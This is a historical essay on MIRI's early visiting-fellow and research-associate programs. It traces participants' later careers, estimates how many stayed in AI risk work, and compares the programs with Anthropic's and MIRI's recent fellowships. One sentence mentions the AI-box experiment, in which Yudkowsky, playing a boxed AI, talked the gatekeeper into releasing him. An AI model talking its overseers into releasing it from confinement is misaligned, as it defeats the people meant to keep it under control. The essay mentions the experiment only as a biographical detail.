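Judging by the dates, the program deserves little credit for either idea. Dewey had finished his paper by April 2011. Slepnev published his model within weeks of becoming an associate, but Nesov had worked out the chicken rule explicitly that April, and several people had been discussing the subject on the mailing list. Slepnev worked as a programmer at Google, which let him do decision theory in his own time but not in the work time it set aside for employees' own projects. He didn't want the institute to pay him as long as he could earn a living by programming.

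Unlike visiting fellows, research associates could contribute without leaving their jobs or moving to California. Barasz was in Switzerland, and Kaj lived in Helsinki.

The title affected how Slepnev worked, at least a little. He told readers that the institute had not sworn him to secrecy and that he still liked working in the open, but that he might now be more careful, to avoid discrediting it with stupid mathematical mistakes. The title may also have encouraged him to write a proper paper. A commenter, apparently Muehlhauser, told him that the result "totally deserves" publication in a mainstream journal, and by July 2012 Slepnev was writing up one of his results. An affiliation and a plane ticket are most useful when an amateur with a good idea has to present it to academics.

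The institute benefited more clearly. It listed the halting-oracle post among its research for December 2011 and progress by associates among its achievements in July 2012. It announced in MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that its research fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than in all past years combined. This was welcome news because Karnofsky had complained that the institute had little to show for itself. But the total would also include any papers that associates would have written anyway. At least two of the eight people the institute thanked for their research in the newsletter, Dewey and Kaj, had been associates.

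The program cost so little that it did not need to lead to much additional research to be worth running. If each of the seven associates took one trip a year at $1,500 (an invented figure), the annual cost would be $10,500. The institute paid Briggs $20,000 for a paper, so at that price the program would justify its cost if it led to slightly more than one additional paper every two years. That seems achievable, though nobody appears to have compared what associates wrote before and after they joined.

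It also let the institute try out colleagues. Kaj was a new associate in April 2012, with two papers on digital minds forthcoming, and by September the institute had hired him as a full-time research fellow. Christiano helped set up SPARC, a week-long camp for exceptionally talented high school mathematicians, held at UC Berkeley that August. The institute hoped to find future researchers there.

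## Who stayed in AI risk work

In its September 2012 newsletter, MIRI thanked eight people for their recent research. Kaj Sotala, Louie Helm and Luke Muehlhauser first came to the institute as unpaid volunteers, and Daniel Dewey had been a research associate. Yudkowsky, Salamon and Shulman were already working on AI risk before the first summer fellows arrived in Santa Clara. Joshua Fox's connection with the programs is unclear.

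Salamon and Shulman both stayed in the field, but the programs can't be credited with recruiting either of them. Salamon was already on staff when she began screening volunteers, and she later helped found the Center for Applied Rationality. MIRI lists Shulman as a visiting fellow on one of his papers, but according to Timelines, he took part in one of Yudkowsky's experiments as early as August 2005. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box, and Shulman, as the gatekeeper, eventually let him out.

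The residential programs and internships did bring in the twelve people below, or at least gave them their first official place at the institute.

| Participant | Program | What came next | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Blume | Summer 2009, then stayed on | Left physics for programming; a donor by 2011 | Unknown |
| Henrik Jonsson | Summer 2009 and a second visit | Looked for a Bay Area job so that he could donate | Unknown |
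| Peter de Blanc | Visiting fellow, 2009 | Paid research at the institute, 2011 | Unknown |
| Amy Willey (later Labenz) | Intern, September 2009 | Chief operating officer, 2010–2012 | Conferences on effective altruism |
| Kaj Sotala | Visiting fellow, 2010; associate, 2012 | Research fellow on the staff, 2012 | Writes about AI and psychology |
| Louie Helm | Santa Clara house, 2010 | Director of development, 2011 | Unknown |
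| Thomas Colthurst | One month, summer 2010 | Still discussing the institute's research in 2013 | Unknown |
| Katja Grace | Visiting fellow, year unknown | Co-founded AI Impacts | Research on AI's future effects |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Visiting fellow, 2011 | Executive director, 2011–2015 | Grantmaking in AI governance |
| John Faben | Boot Camp, 2011 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lincoln Quirk | Boot Camp, 2011 | Co-founded Sendwave, a money-transfer company | Unknown |
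| Jake Nebel | One week, January 2012 | Academic philosophy | Philosophy professor |

### Luke Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser had studied psychology at university but found that he learned faster on his own. He wrote a blog and interviewed philosophers and scientists on his podcast. According to an interview that MIRI published after hiring him, the institute noticed him because he very quickly gained more than 10,000 karma points on LessWrong, where readers award karma by voting on posts and comments.

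Muehlhauser was living in Los Angeles at the time and had not thought of applying. He later said that he had assumed he "wasn't special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow", and that Helm had to talk him into it over Skype.

In March 2011, before he had any position at the institute, he wrote a LessWrong post on how it could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals. He argued that it should, because some donors would take it more seriously and other researchers would find its problems easier to understand. He moved to the Bay Area in April and soon wrote a second post with reasons not to publish in journals. He wrote that they took between four months and two years to publish a paper, and that most of a writer's time went into adjustments after the important ideas were on the page.

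Both posts make sensible points. But publishing more was close to what Karnofsky had wanted from the institute that February, and Muehlhauser stopped treating the lack of publications as his main complaint soon after he began working with the people he had criticized. They may have had the better argument, but a newcomer who wanted to fit in would probably have done the same.

He spent more than a hundred hours working with everyone at the institute on its first strategic plan, helped organize the mini-camp, taught at the Boot Camp and built a website about the intelligence explosion for academics. That August, when the summer fundraiser had raised $31,000 of its $125,000 target, the institute asked donors to mention his name if they wanted it to hire him full-time. The fundraiser eventually raised $250,000, including matching funds, and he and Helm joined the staff on 1 September.

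Muehlhauser was a paid researcher for about two months before he became executive director in November, within nine months of his first contact with the institute. A LessWrong reader asked whether it would look bad for the director to have been an intern so recently. Muehlhauser was not really worried, and said people at the institute did not have to pay their dues. He admitted that the research team "took a hit" when he left it. The fellowship had found the institute a manager, but the institute lost one of its few researchers. This was probably a good exchange, because until recently the institute had had no working donor database.

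Timelines credits Luke Muehlhauser with making MIRI more professional and improving its reputation with donors. While he was director, it changed its name, focused on research and improved its relations with AI researchers and with effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most useful ways to give money and time. In 2015 he joined GiveWell, where Karnofsky had declined to recommend the institute to donors three years earlier. He later led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that began as a GiveWell project.

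Luke Muehlhauser's story is the best evidence that the fellowship made a difference, because he described the moment at which he might not have come. But he was already reading and writing about the institute's work almost full-time, so he might well have ended up there a year later anyway. It seems less likely that he would still have become director, since that depended on his being in Berkeley in 2011, when the institute was tiny and its president was leaving the payroll to start a medical company.

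### Kaj, Helm and Willey

Kaj arrived in April 2010 unsure what he would do after the program, and went home to Finland without a job in AI risk. Two years later he became an associate, and within months the institute hired him. He and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy then wrote a long survey of proposals for dealing with catastrophic risks from AGI. By 2017 he was doing research for the Foundational Research Institute, a group that worked on preventing suffering in the far future, including suffering that advanced AI might cause.

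Helm was in the Santa Clara house by the spring of 2010. He did a lot of volunteer work before the institute made him director of development, and he wrote a book chapter on machine ethics with Muehlhauser. His most valuable contribution may have been the Skype call, which wouldn't appear in a list of papers or job titles.

Amy Willey was an intern in 2009, though it is unclear whether her internship was formally part of the fellowship. She became chief operating officer in April 2010 and produced the Singularity Summit until 2012. That December, Singularity University, a separate organization, announced that it had bought the Summit, and she left MIRI around then. She later organized EA Global, an effective altruism conference that, according to Timelines, took on some of the Summit's character. Whether this counts as AI risk work is debatable. The conferences also cover global health and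 animal welfare, but people who want to work on AI risk have often gone to them to look for colleagues.

### Katja Grace and Justin Shovelain

Katja Grace was a visiting fellow at the institute and at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, according to her Lifeboat Foundation profile from about this time. The profile gives no dates for the fellowships. She was then a student at the Australian National University.

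The profile describes Grace's work on the "Great Filter", whatever stops lifeless planets from producing civilizations visible to others. The fellows in Berkeley were thinking about the same puzzle in early 2011. Grace looked at what people should conclude from the fact that they exist. One principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, is that they should favor theories on which there are more observers in their position.

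For example, suppose a billion planets have had the chance to produce a visible civilization and none has. On one theory, a single planet gets as far as humanity has. On another, a thousand planets get this far, but nearly all then fail. Under the principle, someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely, and assumes all the civilizations are the same size, should favor the second by 1,000 to 1. That is bad news because it puts the difficult part in the future. Critics object that the principle would also make people almost certain, without looking, that the universe is crowded. Grace argued that the principle's main rivals also imply that the future part of the filter is bigger than people would otherwise think.

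On her personal website, Katja Grace describes her current subject as the future impacts of AI. She co-founded AI Impacts, which studies questions that bear on AI forecasting, and co-authored one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017, a survey asking machine learning researchers when they expected AI to outperform people. The survey was close to what the institute had wanted from The Uncertain Future, except that it collected experts' estimates systematically. *Time* has listed her among the 100 most influential people in AI. Of the people in the table, she has probably done the most to continue work on a subject the early fellows studied, but there is no evidence that she took it up because of her visit.

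The evidence for Justin Shovelain is weaker. In his interview with Kaj, Blume mentioned a Justin, without a surname, who had a driver's license when Blume moved into the house. Shovelain also sat in on Karnofsky's interview in Berkeley in February 2011. He probably lived with the fellows, but neither source calls him one, so he is not in the table. He later co-founded Convergence Analysis, a research group on existential risk.

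### People who went elsewhere

Blume and Jonsson both came to Santa Clara to help with the institute's projects, and both left with plans to earn money for it. Blume hoped he might support three interns for a year, which would have cost about as much as Salamon's salary in early 2011. Someone counting only researchers would record both departures as losses, but if Blume had managed this, he would have been worth about as much to the institute as an extra employee, and the institute would have avoided the difficulty of finding one.

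He backed the 2011 fundraiser, so he followed the plan at least for a while, but the amount he gave is unknown. There is no record of what Jonsson donated.

Quirk and Nebel had less to do with AI afterwards. Quirk co-founded Sendwave, which lets people abroad send money cheaply to relatives in Africa and elsewhere. This fits the broader ambition of the Boot Camp, whose application form asked for ideas on making the world a better place. Nebel, already a philosophy student when he visited, became a professional philosopher who writes about value and welfare. He very likely would have done so without the visit.

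Colthurst is hard to classify. On his site thomaswc, he addressed whether it was far too early to worry about self-improving machines. "For a given individual, maybe," he wrote, but for society as a whole almost certainly not. He compared it to thinking about the dangers of nuclear weapons decades before anyone built one. A person who believes this can reasonably spend a month helping and then go back to other work. He stayed interested, and was still critiquing de Blanc's paper on ontological crises in 2013.

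### What the associates did

Most of the associates, by contrast, had jobs or studies elsewhere, and at least Dewey and Slepnev were doing relevant research before they became associates. This table lists the other six associates, since Kaj is in the first table.

| Associate | What came next | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | Future of Humanity Institute, then Open Philanthropy | Unknown |
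| Vladimir Slepnev | Helped run a prize for AI alignment research, 2017–2018 | Unknown |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center, which he founded | Unknown; in US government AI safety from 2024 |
| János Kramar | Google DeepMind | Interpretability research |
| Mihaly Barasz | Co-author of a paper on cooperating programs, 2013 | Unknown |
| Tyrrell McAllister | Unknown | Unknown |

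Dewey then studied superintelligence at Oxford, and in 2015 he joined Open Philanthropy to make grants on AI risk. A former associate and a former visiting fellow thus both became grantmakers at the foundation, which supported MIRI among many other groups.

In a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dewey wrote that he was skeptical of MIRI's main line of mathematical research. He was troubled that so few researchers outside MIRI found it promising, and he thought it might be better to train AI systems to reason and act in ways people approve of, the approach Christiano was working on. Dewey and Christiano, to whom the institute had given the same title in 2011 and 2012, had therefore both moved some way from its view of the problem.

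Christiano has probably been the most influential associate. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of the method companies now use to train language models on people's ratings. In their version, a person watched two short clips of what the software did and picked the better one. OpenAI later used a later version of the method to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions.

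People who worry about AI disagree about whether Christiano's work was good. It gave researchers a practical way to steer models and something real to study. It also made language models much more useful as products, which brought in money for building stronger ones. Christiano clearly stayed in AI risk work, but that does not settle whether the risk went down. A similar doubt applies to one of the few career successes the institute mentioned to Karnofsky in February 2011, Google's hiring of "a friend of the community" for its AGI team. By the institute's own argument, helping a company build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe could be worse than doing nothing.

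### How many stayed

The best-defined group is the 15 people of summer 2009. None of them has been traced to 2014, so the share who were still in AI risk work five years later is not yet known. Only Blume and Jonsson are confirmed by name, and the institute's biographies of the group would be the natural starting list for finding the others. If Grace was there that summer, at least one of the 15 is still in the field.

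The count for the residential programs as a whole is rougher. Six of the twelve people in the first table later had paid work connected with AI risk: de Blanc, Willey, Kaj, Helm, Grace and Muehlhauser. But half is certainly too high for participants in general. About 15 people came in the summer of 2009, the Boot Camp had ten places, and Kaj, Colthurst, komponisto, Muehlhauser and Nebel came at other times. That makes at least 30 or so participants, of whom six would be 20 percent. Both six and 30 are minimums, because some of the untraced fellows may also have stayed in AI risk work and there were certainly more than 30 fellows.

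A larger share of the seven associates stayed in AI risk work. Around 2017, five years after most of them joined, at least Christiano, Dewey and Kaj were working on AI risk. That is 43 percent, not counting Slepnev, who helped run a prize alongside other work. The difference is weak evidence about which program was more effective, because the institute chose associates partly for already doing this kind of research, and people usually continue the work they have started.

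People who stayed in the field are also much easier to find than people who left. Suppose 100 people took part in a program and 20 stayed in the field. Those 20 have published papers and put up professional websites, so a researcher might find 18 of them. The other 80 have little reason to mention two months in Santa Clara, so the researcher might find only 20 of them. Among the 38 people found, 18, or 47 percent, would have stayed, which is more than twice the true rate of 20 percent.

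Even a complete list would not show the most important number, which is how many people entered the field because of the program. If 15 of those 20 would have gone into it anyway, the program changed five careers. Salamon asked for people with a passion for reducing existential risk, and most applicants already read LessWrong, so many of them would probably have entered the field without a visit. But a visit could also have effects other than a career in the field. For example, Blume discovered that he was not suited to writing papers, and Helm recruited somebody else.

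Participants' own memories help a little. Blume told Kaj that living in the house had pushed him to take on new responsibilities, "and I think that's made me stronger". His account is more believable than general praise because he credited Salamon and Nelson with helping him become more organized. Former participants' criticism is mostly about the institute, not the fellowship. Dewey doubted the institute's research program, and Muehlhauser agreed with much of what Karnofsky wrote about its past management. Neither described a bad time as a fellow or associate. People who had a bad time and then left the field would be the least likely to have written about it where others in the field would see it.

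### Fellowships that publish their results

The institute apparently never published figures on what became of its fellows. The closest it came was Salamon's statement in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* that many people reported "learning and growing more here than in any other period of their lives", but she did not say how many, or out of how many.

Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in the AI safety research fellowship it has run since early 2025. Over 65 percent have published work from their fellowship, and over 35 percent of the fellows in past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. The company says it has supported many more in working on safety at other organizations, but gives no figure.

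The institute could not have matched Anthropic's 35 percent hiring rate in Santa Clara. That would have meant hiring five of the 15 people there in 2009, and the institute had only four full-time employees in early 2011. A program's hiring rate depends on how many jobs the organization has to offer as well as on how good the fellows are. Anthropic also gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing, which is what the institute's entire fellowship cost per month in early 2011, including everyone's food and housing.

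The publication rate is a fairer comparison, though the work has changed. Anthropic's fellows spend four months on an experimental project chosen from their mentors' ideas. In one project, fellows had a language model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference, but only if both had started from the same base model. Researchers can run and write up an experiment like this within months. A fellow in 2010 had no such models to experiment on and often had to come up with the research question as well as answer it, with little supervision.

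Anthropic's figures, like Salamon's statement, come from a call for applicants, so Anthropic had the same reason to choose flattering ones. The figures are still far more useful than her statement because an outsider can compare them with next year's. They do not show what the fellows would have done without the program. Anthropic accepts people who can already do research well, and many would presumably have found safety jobs anyway. Following the finalists it narrowly turned down would give a better idea of what difference the program made, as it would have for the Boot Camp.

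MIRI now runs fellowships quite differently. *Announcing*, its call for a 2026 fellowship with its technical governance team, offered $1,200 a week for eight weeks, or $9,600 in total, whereas the 2010 fellowship was unpaid. Fellows would work 40 hours a week, mostly from home, after a first week together in Berkeley. During that week they could choose a project from a list or design their own, and the team would guide them for the remaining seven. Like Salamon in 2010, MIRI wanted people who could work on their own for long stretches.

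One of the main goals was to find full-time employees, whom MIRI can easily count. It planned to take five to twenty people, depending on the applicants, so each hire would add 5 to 20 percentage points to the success rate.
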